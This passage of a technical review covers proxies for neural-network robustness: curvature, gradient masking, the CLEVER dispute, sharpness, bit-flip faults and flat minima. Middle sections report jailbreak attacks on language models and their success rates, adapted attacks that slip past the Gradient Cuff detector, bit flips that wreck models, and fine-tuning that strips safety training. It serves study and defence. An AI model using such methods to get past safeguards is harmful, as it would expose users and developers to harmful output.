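If the gradient points elsewhere, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance. With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, the distance is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.25 when ν is 24. As the gradient shrinks to zero, the distance approaches a finite value, √(2c/ν). With c still equal to 1, an attacker therefore needs to move an image with zero gradient and a curvature of 8 by only 0.5, half the distance needed when the gradient is 1 and there is no curvature.

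Curvature at a single point can mislead in the same way as the gradient. The scores of a ReLU network are linear within each region of inputs, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and all the bending happens at the boundaries between regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared the gradients at two points a small but finite distance h apart. Their method, curvature regularization, adds this difference to the training loss:

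L(x) + γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector based on the signs of the gradient, along which they expected high curvature, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This term makes the gradient change less from one point to the next, whereas a gradient penalty makes it smaller.

They applied the penalty for 20 epochs to networks already trained normally. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4% with the penalty and 45.8% with adversarial training. The penalty needs two backward passes per update, whereas a strong attack needs about ten. They had measured a large drop in curvature after adversarial training, but that could have been a side effect. Since reducing curvature directly gave most of the same robustness, lower curvature is probably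 a large part of the reason adversarial training works.

However, low curvature alone doesn't make a model robust. The logistic classifier's margin has no curvature, yet the classifier is easy to fool. Without curvature, the formula reduces to c/‖g‖, so the gradient must also be small for the model to be robust. The penalty probably works because the gradient is already small on images the model classifies confidently, and limiting its change keeps it small in the surrounding region.

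Later work has tried to control curvature through network design. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent a common problem in adversarial training, where robustness keeps improving on the training images but not on new ones. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits for its layers, and uses it to certify a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted label. The limit holds at every point within that distance, which comparing two gradients can't guarantee.

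### Gradient masking

When the classifier's weights are ten times their original size, the gradient is tiny but its signs are correct, and PGD uses only the signs. At a hundred times, the probability of the wrong label is about 10⁻⁶⁵. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow, although a change of 6.2/255 per pixel would still flip the label.

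This is an example of gradient masking, which is a particularly serious problem for a gradient-based proxy because it also undermines the usual check on the proxy, a gradient-based attack. The small gradient norm makes the model look robust, and so does the attack's failure.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's own paper had set.

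Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found several ways a defence can make gradients useless. It may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. It may randomize the image or the network, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or it may pass the image through a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. To get around the first problem, they ran the defended model normally but calculated the gradient as if the step were a similar, smooth function, a technique they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For randomized defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. The table shows some of the results.

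| Defence | Source of the masking | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Converts pixel values to strings of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | As above | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Random, non-differentiable image processing | Over 60% | 0% |
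| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long computation that cleans the image | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Because the encoding weakened the attacks used during training, the model never learned to resist strong ones. The only two defences that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training.

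Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Raising the limit on the change doesn't raise the success rate.

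The second sign already appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial examples made on another model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Researchers later began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this because the signs don't cover every case of masking. They focus mainly on defences that inject random noise into the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics for the degree of masking, so that evaluators would not have to design a special attack for every suspicious model.

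Evaluators now usually combine several checks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, for example, increased PGD from 20 steps to 100 on their larger network, and its accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. To check that the gradients were useful, they also tried an attack that doesn't use them. Accuracy under that attack was 44.5%, so it was weaker than PGD, as expected if the gradients were useful. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack for the same reason. Athalye and colleagues consider it essential to use an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. They also suggest running many attacks and counting an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

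### The dispute over CLEVER

The search for a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack led to a score called CLEVER. An attack that succeeds gives an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved one that extends the ratio of the margin to its gradient:

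β = min over wrong classes j of ( f_c(x) − f_j(x) ) / L_j

Here f_c(x) is the score of the predicted class, f_j(x) is the score of class j, and L_j is the largest gradient norm of f_c − f_j in the surrounding region. A change smaller than β that stays within that region cannot alter the label. The bound accounts for curvature because it uses the largest gradient in the region instead of the gradient at the image.

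Finding the true value of L_j would mean checking every point in the region. CLEVER instead measures the gradient at many random points and uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum from the largest values observed. Its scores agreed well with the size of the changes that strong attacks needed. However, the method takes a lot of computation for a proxy. A later test used 200 batches of 1,024 samples, or more than 200,000 gradients, to score one image against one wrong class, whereas a 20-step PGD attack needs 20 gradients.

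Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's counterexample rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels before the image enters an undefended network. This barely changes the network's behaviour, but the rounding function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps. Random sampling will almost surely find only zero gradients, so CLEVER will rate the network as highly robust.

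The theorem does not cover functions with jumps, so this example alone might not count against it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which the theorem does cover. Narrowing the ramps makes the probability of sampling a point on one as small as desired, while the true maximum gradient keeps growing. Rounding error can unintentionally have a similar effect. CLEVER does not detect this, so someone who obtains a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate is wrong.

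Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that the score uses logits, which avoids the flattening caused by confident probabilities, and that sampling many points helps it escape small flat areas. They adopted BPDA to handle rounding and similar steps. They tested this on an ImageNet network by reducing the images to three bits per colour channel or compressing them as JPEGs, both of which mask gradients. For the most likely wrong class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with bit reduction and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking did not make the network look more robust.

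This reply answers the staircase example for an evaluator who knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work in that situation, and the reply gives no way to detect masking that nobody has noticed. The theorem remains valid, but a score based on samples may miss the largest gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still includes CLEVER among the ways to estimate a network's sensitivity near a given input.

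### Token gradients in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector called an embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding predicts the effect of moving that vector a tiny distance, but someone typing a prompt can only replace one token with another. If the replacement moves the embedding from a to b, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is g·(b − a), but the distance between a and b may be too large for the estimate to be accurate. Unlike a change to an image, a token replacement can't be shrunk until the estimate becomes accurate, because there are no intermediate tokens to use. Small embedding gradients are therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a different wording.

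Attacks on aligned language models give some indirect evidence of how much these gradients help. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested several jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They tried each of the following on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with the same 100 requests. GCG, which uses token gradients to choose replacements, succeeded on 13%. Two attacks that don't need gradients succeeded more often. LLM-Fuzzer, which generates variations of prompts written by people, succeeded on 49%, and X-Teaming, in which other language models plan and adjust a conversation over several turns, succeeded on 91%.

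For an image classifier, black-box attacks that beat a white-box attack would suggest gradient masking. The comparison is less clear here because GCG adds a string of tokens to a request, while X-Teaming can rewrite the whole conversation. Still, the results show that resistance to a gradient-based attack is weak evidence that a language model is safe from other attacks.

### Detecting jailbreaks from gradients

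Gradients may be more useful for detecting jailbreaks than for predicting how vulnerable a model is to them. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) define the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it. They found that this loss tends to be lower and to have a larger gradient for malicious prompts than for harmless ones. This is probably because a successful jailbreak only just suppresses a refusal, so a slight disturbance can bring it back, whereas the model answers a harmless prompt either way.

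Gradient Cuff first generates ten responses to a prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, it adds a small random vector to all the prompt's embeddings, generates ten more responses and measures how the refusal rate changes. It does this for ten random vectors and combines the results into an estimate of the gradient. If the norm of this estimate exceeds a threshold, it treats the prompt as a jailbreak. The method has to estimate the gradient because it detects refusals by looking for certain phrases, which is not a differentiable step.

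The estimate is also noisy. Ten responses give the refusal rate only in steps of 0.1, and the method divides the difference by a step size of 0.02, so one more refusal changes the estimated slope by 5. If the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, chance alone will often produce a large "gradient", even if moving the embeddings has no effect. A large value therefore need not reflect a steep loss. The noise may still help detection, since a prompt that the model never refuses gives an estimate of zero.

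In the original tests against six kinds of jailbreak, the gradient step raised the share of malicious prompts rejected from 69.8% to 88.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 29.6% to 74.3% on Vicuna-7B. Rejections of harmless prompts also rose, from 1.2% to 2.2% on Llama and from 0.8% to 3.4% on Vicuna. Hu and colleagues also adapted three of the attacks to target the detector. Most results changed little, but the rejection rate for one attack on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. The adapted attacks tended to produce prompts with smaller refusal-loss gradients, so an attacker can sometimes lower this proxy while keeping the harmful request.

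Other researchers have since tested Gradient Cuff on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 23.7% to 14.8%, close to the 13.5% of the best detector they tested. One of the attacks, X-Teaming, still succeeded 64% of the time, though every other detector did worse against it. Gradient Cuff also wrongly blocked 8.3% of a set of ordinary instructions, more than any other method. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 2.4% across six attacks, down from 10.0% without a defence. They also found that Gradient Cuff had high rates of false alarms and added about 40 seconds per prompt to a model that normally responded in under one second.

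The two studies' results differ widely on one multi-turn attack, ActorAttack. Wang and colleagues report that 64.8% of its prompts got past Gradient Cuff, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.3%. A different threshold is unlikely to explain this, because the results for most of the other shared attacks are within about two percentage points of each other. The gap on ActorAttack is even larger for Prompt Guard, a detector that doesn't use gradients, at 99.5% and 0%. The studies probably presented the multi-turn conversations to the detectors in different ways.

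GradSafe, another detector, uses the direction of a gradient instead of its size. It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely, and compares that gradient with a reference from known unsafe prompts. Both studies found that GradSafe let through more than 60% of jailbreak prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) adapts it to check prompts without decrypting them. Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that uses no gradients. It asks the model to grade a prompt's harmfulness and reads the probabilities that the model gives to different numbers. In their own tests, this reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks to 0.1% and added less than a second.

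## Sharpness: how much the loss changes when the weights change

Sharpness measures how much the loss changes when the weights change and the data stay fixed, whereas the measures described so far change the input. Most research on sharpness concerns generalization, meaning how well a model performs on new data, and the standard definitions come from that work. They apply to security most directly when an attacker, a hardware fault or a later user actually changes the weights.

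### From a change in the weights to a rise in the loss

Let L(θ) be the average loss over a dataset and δ a change to the weights θ. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that any change of length ρ or less can cause:

S_max = max { L(θ + δ) − L(θ) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ }

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when δ is random noise, with an independent normal value of variance σ² for each weight:

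S_avg = E[ L(θ + δ) ] − L(θ)

Two other common measures are the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and the trace of H, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace equals the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The second-order Taylor estimate of the rise in loss, g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, connects the four measures. Here g is the gradient with respect to the weights, and it is zero at a minimum. The worst change then lies along the eigenvector of λ_max, which gives S_max ≈ ½ρ²λ_max. For random noise, the average of δᵢδⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of H contributes and S_avg ≈ ½σ² tr(H).

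Noise on n weights has a typical length of ρ = σ√n and raises the loss by about ½ρ² times tr(H)/n, the mean eigenvalue. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) notes from earlier measurements that most eigenvalues in deep networks are close to zero, so the mean can be far below the maximum. Suppose a network has a million weights, ten eigenvalues of 100, and zeros for the rest. With ρ = 0.1, the worst change raises the loss by 0.5, which is 100,000 times the 0.000005 from a typical random change. An adversarial change to an image also has a larger effect than random noise, but the ratio in the logistic example was only 55.

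Away from a minimum, the gradient doesn't change the estimate of S_avg, because its contribution averages out over random noise. But a worst-case change can point along the gradient, so S_max can reach about ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λ_max. The gradient term dominates when the change is small, because it is proportional to ρ while the curvature term is proportional to ρ². With λ_max = 100 and ρ = 0.001, the gradient contributes more than the curvature once its norm exceeds 0.05. This is common in practice, because weights that minimize the average training loss rarely minimize the loss on a test set or a single batch.

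### Measuring sharpness in a trained network

Researchers can't check every direction in a space of millions of weights, so they search for one that sharply raises the loss, much as PGD does for inputs. For each batch of test examples, Liu and colleagues start from the trained weights and take five steps of size 0.0002 along the gradient to raise the loss on that batch. If the change to any weight tensor (one of the arrays of weights that make up a layer) becomes longer than 0.001, they shrink it back to that length. They record the rise in loss and restore the original weights before the next batch. The reported sharpness is the average rise over the whole test set.

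The result estimates worst-case sharpness and reflects both the gradient and the curvature. Five steps may miss the worst direction for a batch, which makes the estimate too low. However, each batch has its own worst change, and the average of these maxima is at least as large as the average rise that any single change could cause across all the batches. The permitted total change also grows with the square root of the number of tensors, so values for different architectures are hard to compare. With 64 tensors, for example, it is √64 × 0.001, or 0.008.

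Sharpness can vary considerably between training runs of the same kind of model. Liu and colleagues report average sharpness of 0.041 and 0.059 for their two groups of CIFAR-10 models with nearly equal accuracy. The standard deviation over three training runs was about 0.014 in each group, so the difference between the groups is not much larger than the variation within them.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

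Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns worst-case sharpness into a training objective. Ordinary training minimizes L(θ). SAM minimizes the worst loss within distance ρ:

min over θ of max { L(θ + δ) : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ }

Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so SAM uses the first-order solution. It computes the gradient g on a batch and temporarily moves the weights to θ + ρg/‖g‖. It then computes the gradient there, returns to θ and uses the second gradient for the update. Each training step therefore needs two gradient computations instead of the usual one.

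To first order, the worst loss is L(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM penalizes the gradient with respect to the weights, much as training on adversarial examples penalizes the gradient with respect to the input. The second gradient is approximately

g + ρHg/‖g‖

The last term steers training away from sharply curved regions, although SAM never calculates the Hessian.

SAM's temporary move raises the loss on the current batch, but it may lower the loss on others. *VASSO* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2025) tested how much this matters by computing the move on one random batch and the update on another. SAM then lost almost all of its advantage in test accuracy over ordinary training. The authors attribute the problem to noise in the gradient, which was at least ten times as strong as the signal when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their method makes the move more stable from batch to batch, and it improved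 accuracy on image and translation tasks.

It isn't settled whether SAM works by reducing sharpness over the whole dataset. Other researchers have found that SAM improves accuracy more when it uses a smaller part of the batch to compute how to perturb the weights, even though a smaller part represents the whole dataset less well. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern for image classifiers but the opposite for a translation model.

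### The same function can be sharp or flat

Sharpness depends on how a network represents a function as well as on the function itself. Consider a model that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and suppose that it should return its input unchanged. For an input of 1, the squared-error loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights with a product of 1 is a minimum, and all such pairs compute the same function. At these points the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂².

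The trace is 2 with weights (1, 1) and about 100 with weights (10, 0.1). Changing the weights by a vector of length 0.1 can raise the loss by at most 0.011 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, where adding 0.1 to the smaller weight doubles it. A user who only sends inputs and reads outputs could not tell the two models apart.

Dinh and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that ReLU networks have the same problem. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the function unchanged. The second derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights are divided by α², and those for the next layer are multiplied by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large λ_max. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around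 a minimum in which the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues showed that this volume is infinite for every minimum they considered, so it can't distinguish between them either.

Adversarial inputs and membership queries exploit the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function are equally vulnerable to them, even if one is fifty times as sharp. Unlike sharpness, the input gradient is the same for both networks, because it is a derivative of the function itself.

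The objection is weaker for models that share an architecture and a training recipe. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² almost constant, so training that starts from two equal weights cannot end at (10, 0.1). The objection is stronger when the models differ in architecture, starting weights or recipe. *Flatness is a False Friend* replies that rescaling also changes the gradient, so the same argument would count against training by gradient descent. But a proxy's values must be comparable across models, while training only needs a direction that lowers the loss.

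### Adaptive and relative measures

One repair is to measure each change relative to the weight it affects. An adaptive measure replaces the limit ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ with

Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

Substituting δᵢ = |wᵢ|uᵢ turns each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian into |wᵢwⱼ|Hᵢⱼ. In the two-weight example, every entry of the new matrix is 1 at every minimum, so its trace is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

A coarser version, used in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), scales a random direction so that its length within each layer equals the length of that layer's weights. A step of 0.1 then changes every layer's weights by 10% of their length. This removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not the effect of rescaling a single ReLU unit by multiplying its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α. The adaptive measure corrects for both kinds of rescaling,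 while the procedure of Liu and colleagues corrects for neither because it applies the same limit of 0.001 to every tensor, however large its weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes one of several measures that stay the same under such transformations.

Confidence still affects measured sharpness. Multiplying the weights of the earlier logistic classifier by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but reduces the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights by a factor of about 490,000. Measuring changes relative to the weights offsets only a factor of 100, so the more confident classifier still looks about 4,900 times as flat. *Flatness is a False Friend* likewise argues that penalties on large weights should increase Hessian-based sharpness. In the two-weight example, such a penalty would reduce it, because the trace is the sum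 of the squared weights. A difference in sharpness between two models may therefore reflect how strongly each training recipe penalized large weights, and the direction of that effect depends on the loss.

### Bit flips in memory

The scale problem arises because ordinary users and attackers never change the weights. But some faults can, as when radiation, an unstable power supply or a deliberate attack on the memory flips some of the bits that store them.

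In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 13 chosen bits among the 93 million weight bits of an ImageNet classifier. This reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point. The difference resembles the one between worst-case and average-case sharpness. A Taylor estimate would still be a poor guide to the damage, because it relies on changes being small, and in a common 8-bit format one flip can change a weight by about as much as the largest weight in its tensor.

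Large language models have the same weakness. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit can reduce the accuracy of several models to nearly zero, and that such bits occur in many layers and kinds of weights. However, *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing one bit to flip in three language models and found that the damage ranged from almost none to severe. One of the models was much more resistant than the others. Some flips also had effects that accuracy did not capture. They barely lowered a model's score on multiple-choice questions but led it to give the same answer to more than half of them.

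In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) explain why a few weights matter so much. In each of 500 trials, they randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model. Most of the damaged models predicted text almost as well as before, but 26 broke down. The failures they traced involved weights that multiply one unusually large internal signal. Its magnitude reached about 6, while neighbouring signals mostly stayed below 0.2. The signal also multiplies any error in these weights, so an error has about 30 times the effect it would have in a weight that multiplies a neighbouring signal.

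Their defence spreads the large signal over many weights. If X holds the signals entering a layer and W its weights, then for any rotation matrix Q,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The computer stores QᵀW instead of W and rotates the signals to match, which leaves the layer's function unchanged apart from rounding. With this defence, none of the tested models broke down in 1,000 trials with random flips, and targeted attacks needed more flips to cause serious damage. Processing a prompt took 5% to 14% longer, and generating text took up to 10% longer. The tests covered only changes to the main weight matrices, not to other stored values.

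The rotation makes the model less vulnerable to bit flips, but in exact arithmetic it changes none of the four sharpness measures defined at the start, because it leaves a ball of radius ρ and the Hessian's eigenvalues unchanged. A bit flip changes one weight at a time, and these measures don't depend on which directions in weight space correspond to individual weights. Rescaling layers causes the opposite error, changing sharpness without changing vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

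### Compression and ordinary fine-tuning

Owners and users also change weights for ordinary reasons. They may round the weights to fewer bits, delete the smallest ones to save memory, or fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). Liu and colleagues tested how well sharpness predicts the harm from such changes in three seven-billion-parameter language models trained for mathematics. Instruct went through conventional instruction training, while SimpleRL and PRIME went through simplified reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's sharpness on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the drop in its average score over seven mathematics tests.

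| Model | Sharpness | Points lost after rounding to 4 bits | Points lost after fine-tuning on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| SimpleRL | 0.91 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| PRIME | 0.56 | 5.9 | 32.9 |

The flattest model lost the least both times. But PRIME lost far more than SimpleRL despite its lower sharpness, so sharpness ranked these two in the wrong order. On a second set of problems, their sharpness was almost the same (0.50 and 0.52), so it doesn't explain the large difference in damage either.

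A test on image models gave a similar result. Two groups of models with nearly equal accuracy on TinyImageNet had sharpness of 0.055 and 0.060. When the smallest half of the weights were deleted, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points in the flatter group and 17.3 in the sharper one. Sharpness predicted which group would lose more accuracy, but it was only about 10% higher in the sharper group, which did not indicate that the drop would be about eleven times as large. One likely reason is that the measurement moves each tensor by at most 0.001, whereas pruning, rounding and fine-tuning can move the weights much further and in other directions.

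### Fine-tuning and the loss of safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo that training. Peng and colleagues studied this by randomly changing the weights of four open models and measuring how often each changed model complied with 80 harmful requests. The models stayed about as safe as before within a certain distance of their original weights, but abruptly lost their safety beyond it. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin.

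The VISAGE score measures how far the compliance rate stays below 100%, averaged over random weight changes of up to half of each layer's norm. Because it averages over random directions, it resembles average-case sharpness, with compliance in place of the loss. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.

Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples left both models complying with most harmful requests. Llama-2, with the higher score, complied slightly less often, but the difference was never more than about four percentage points on the full set of 520 requests. Such similar results from only two models are weak support for using the score as a proxy. Peng and colleagues' defensive finding is clearer, because adding an equal number of safe examples to the harmful ones kept both models about as safe as they were originally.

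A wide basin offers little protection against harmful fine-tuning because it doesn't move the weights at random. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random weight changes with the worst changes they could find. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave safety intact at a noise level of σ = 0.01. Along the worst direction, even the smallest change they plotted destroyed all the abilities they tested.

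Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The change from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's later version had effects similar to a random change. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, which differed more from the original training data, damaged the model's abilities after the weights had moved a shorter distance. Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly destroyed safety but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact, so tests of those abilities wouldn't have revealed the damage.

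Chen and colleagues also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including the harmful kind. Let p be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, when its weights carry random noise of size σ. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D, the average score with the same noise is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and their own figures show how loose. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once D reaches 0.0038. The noise itself, spread over seven billion weights, has a length of about 250. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a single step of Adam, a standard training algorithm, can move the weights by about 0.8, so the guarantee would fail almost immediately in practice. It also applies only to a model that runs with noise in its weights.

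Their experiments give a better reason to widen the basin. They trained a small language model (127 million parameters) while adding random noise to its weights, which lowers average-case sharpness, and then fine-tuned it on new data. This model lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with SAM or with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Reducing average-case sharpness may thus be the better goal when the later fine-tuning is well-intentioned. The experiment didn't test harmful fine-tuning, for which the worst direction matters more.

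Another approach is to restrict the fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) aims to keep fine-tuning within the safety basin, which it defines as the set of weight changes along two random directions for which the attack success rate stays below a threshold. Because these directions are random, the width of the basin does not by itself determine how far fine-tuning can safely go.

Researchers disagree about whether basins are specific to safety. Peng and colleagues found that scores for mathematics, history and policy declined gradually as the weights moved away from their original values. Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics and coding too, but mainly when they marked each generated answer as right or wrong. When they used the model's probabilities for the answers instead, the decline was smooth. The sharp edge may come partly from the scoring, since a gradual change in probabilities can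 abruptly change the generated answer. A measure based on the loss would detect the gradual change but not the point where refusals stop.

Deliberate edits to the weights can also do unintended damage. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tried to remove single skills from a model that controls a robot arm by subtracting the change in weights that training on each skill had produced. This removed five of ten skills completely, but on average the model kept only 52% of its success at the other tasks, and each of the five edits seriously harmed at least one unrelated skill. In an earlier test, a random change of the same size reduced success at the target skill by only 25%. They argue that measuring the loss on fixed data cannot reveal such harm because a robot's small errors can add up over a whole task. They therefore say evaluators need to run the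 edited model on every skill.

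## Whether flat minima protect against adversarial inputs

Researchers have long suspected that flatter models are harder to fool, even though an adversarial attack changes the input rather than the weights. They reason that, within a single layer, a small change to the features has the same effect as a small change to the weights. This argument is exact for one layer and one image, but much weaker for a whole network. In experiments, flatter models resist very small attacks better than sharper models do, but they hardly resist larger ones.

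### Turning a change in the features into a change in the weights

Suppose a layer multiplies a feature vector φ by a weight matrix W, and an attack on the image changes the features to φ + η. The layer's output becomes Wφ + Wη. The original features would give the same output if the weights changed by

ΔW = W η φᵀ / ‖φ‖²

Since φᵀφ = ‖φ‖², multiplying ΔW by φ gives Wη, and so

(W + ΔW)φ = W(φ + η)

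The length of ΔW, with all its entries treated as one vector, is ‖Wη‖/‖φ‖. It follows that

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ≤ ‖η‖ / ‖φ‖

A 1% change in the features therefore has the same effect on the output as a change of at most 1% in the weights. For example, weights (2, 1) and features (3, 4) give an output of 10. Changing the features by (0.3, 0.1) raises it to 10.7, and so does changing the weights by (0.084, 0.112). If no weight change of that relative size raises the loss much, the attack can't raise it much either.

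However, ΔW depends on both φ and η, so each image needs its own weight change. Sharpness over a dataset measures the effect of one change shared by all the images. It can be low even if each image's own change would raise the loss on that image, so the argument needs the sharpness of the loss on the individual image. The argument also starts from a change in the features, and the earlier layers may turn a tiny change in the image into a large one there.

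### Sharpness in the last layer

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, develop this argument for the weights w that convert a network's final features into class scores. They use relative sharpness, which is the trace of the Hessian with respect to w, multiplied by ‖w‖². If ŷⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j, the Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is diag(ŷ) − ŷŷᵀ. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, so the Hessian with respect to w combines this matrix with φφᵀ, and its trace is the product of their traces. For a single image, relative sharpness is therefore

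κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)

Multiplying the features by a constant and dividing w by the same constant leaves κ unchanged, which removes one of the scale problems of ordinary sharpness. But κ still depends heavily on the model's confidence. With two classes, the sum in its formula is 0.5 when the model gives both classes equal probability, 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%, and 0.0002 at 99.99%. The correct label doesn't appear in that formula, so κ is equally low for a confident mistake and a confident correct answer.

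Walter and colleagues also show that, in ReLU networks built from linear, convolutional and batch-normalization layers, the curvature with respect to each earlier layer's weights comes from the curvature at the output, so they study only the last layer. The result doesn't carry over to transformers, because attention layers add curvature of their own.

### What the bound guarantees

To get from features back to images, Walter and colleagues make three assumptions. The feature extractor, meaning all the layers before w, moves the features at most L times as far as the image moves. The feature vector has a length of at least r. Images are scaled to a length of at most 1. An attack of ℓ2 size δ then changes the features by at most Lδ/r of their length, which corresponds to a relative weight change of at most the same size. By the second-order estimate, the resulting rise in loss is at most ½(Lδ/r)²κ.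 With a term for the error in that estimate, the published bound for an attacked image ξ is

loss(ξ) − loss(x) ≤ L²δ²κ / (2r²) + k·m·L⁶δ³ / (24r³)

where k is the number of classes and m the number of features. A flatter loss reduces the first term but not the second, which grows with the cube of the distance. Even a κ of zero therefore guarantees a small rise in loss only within a limited distance. This is the sense in which Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness.

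The bound leaves out the first-order term by assuming that the weights minimize the loss on the image. But cross-entropy on a single image has no minimum at finite weights, and its gradient shrinks at the same rate as κ as confidence rises, so for a small enough attack the missing term is larger than the curvature term.

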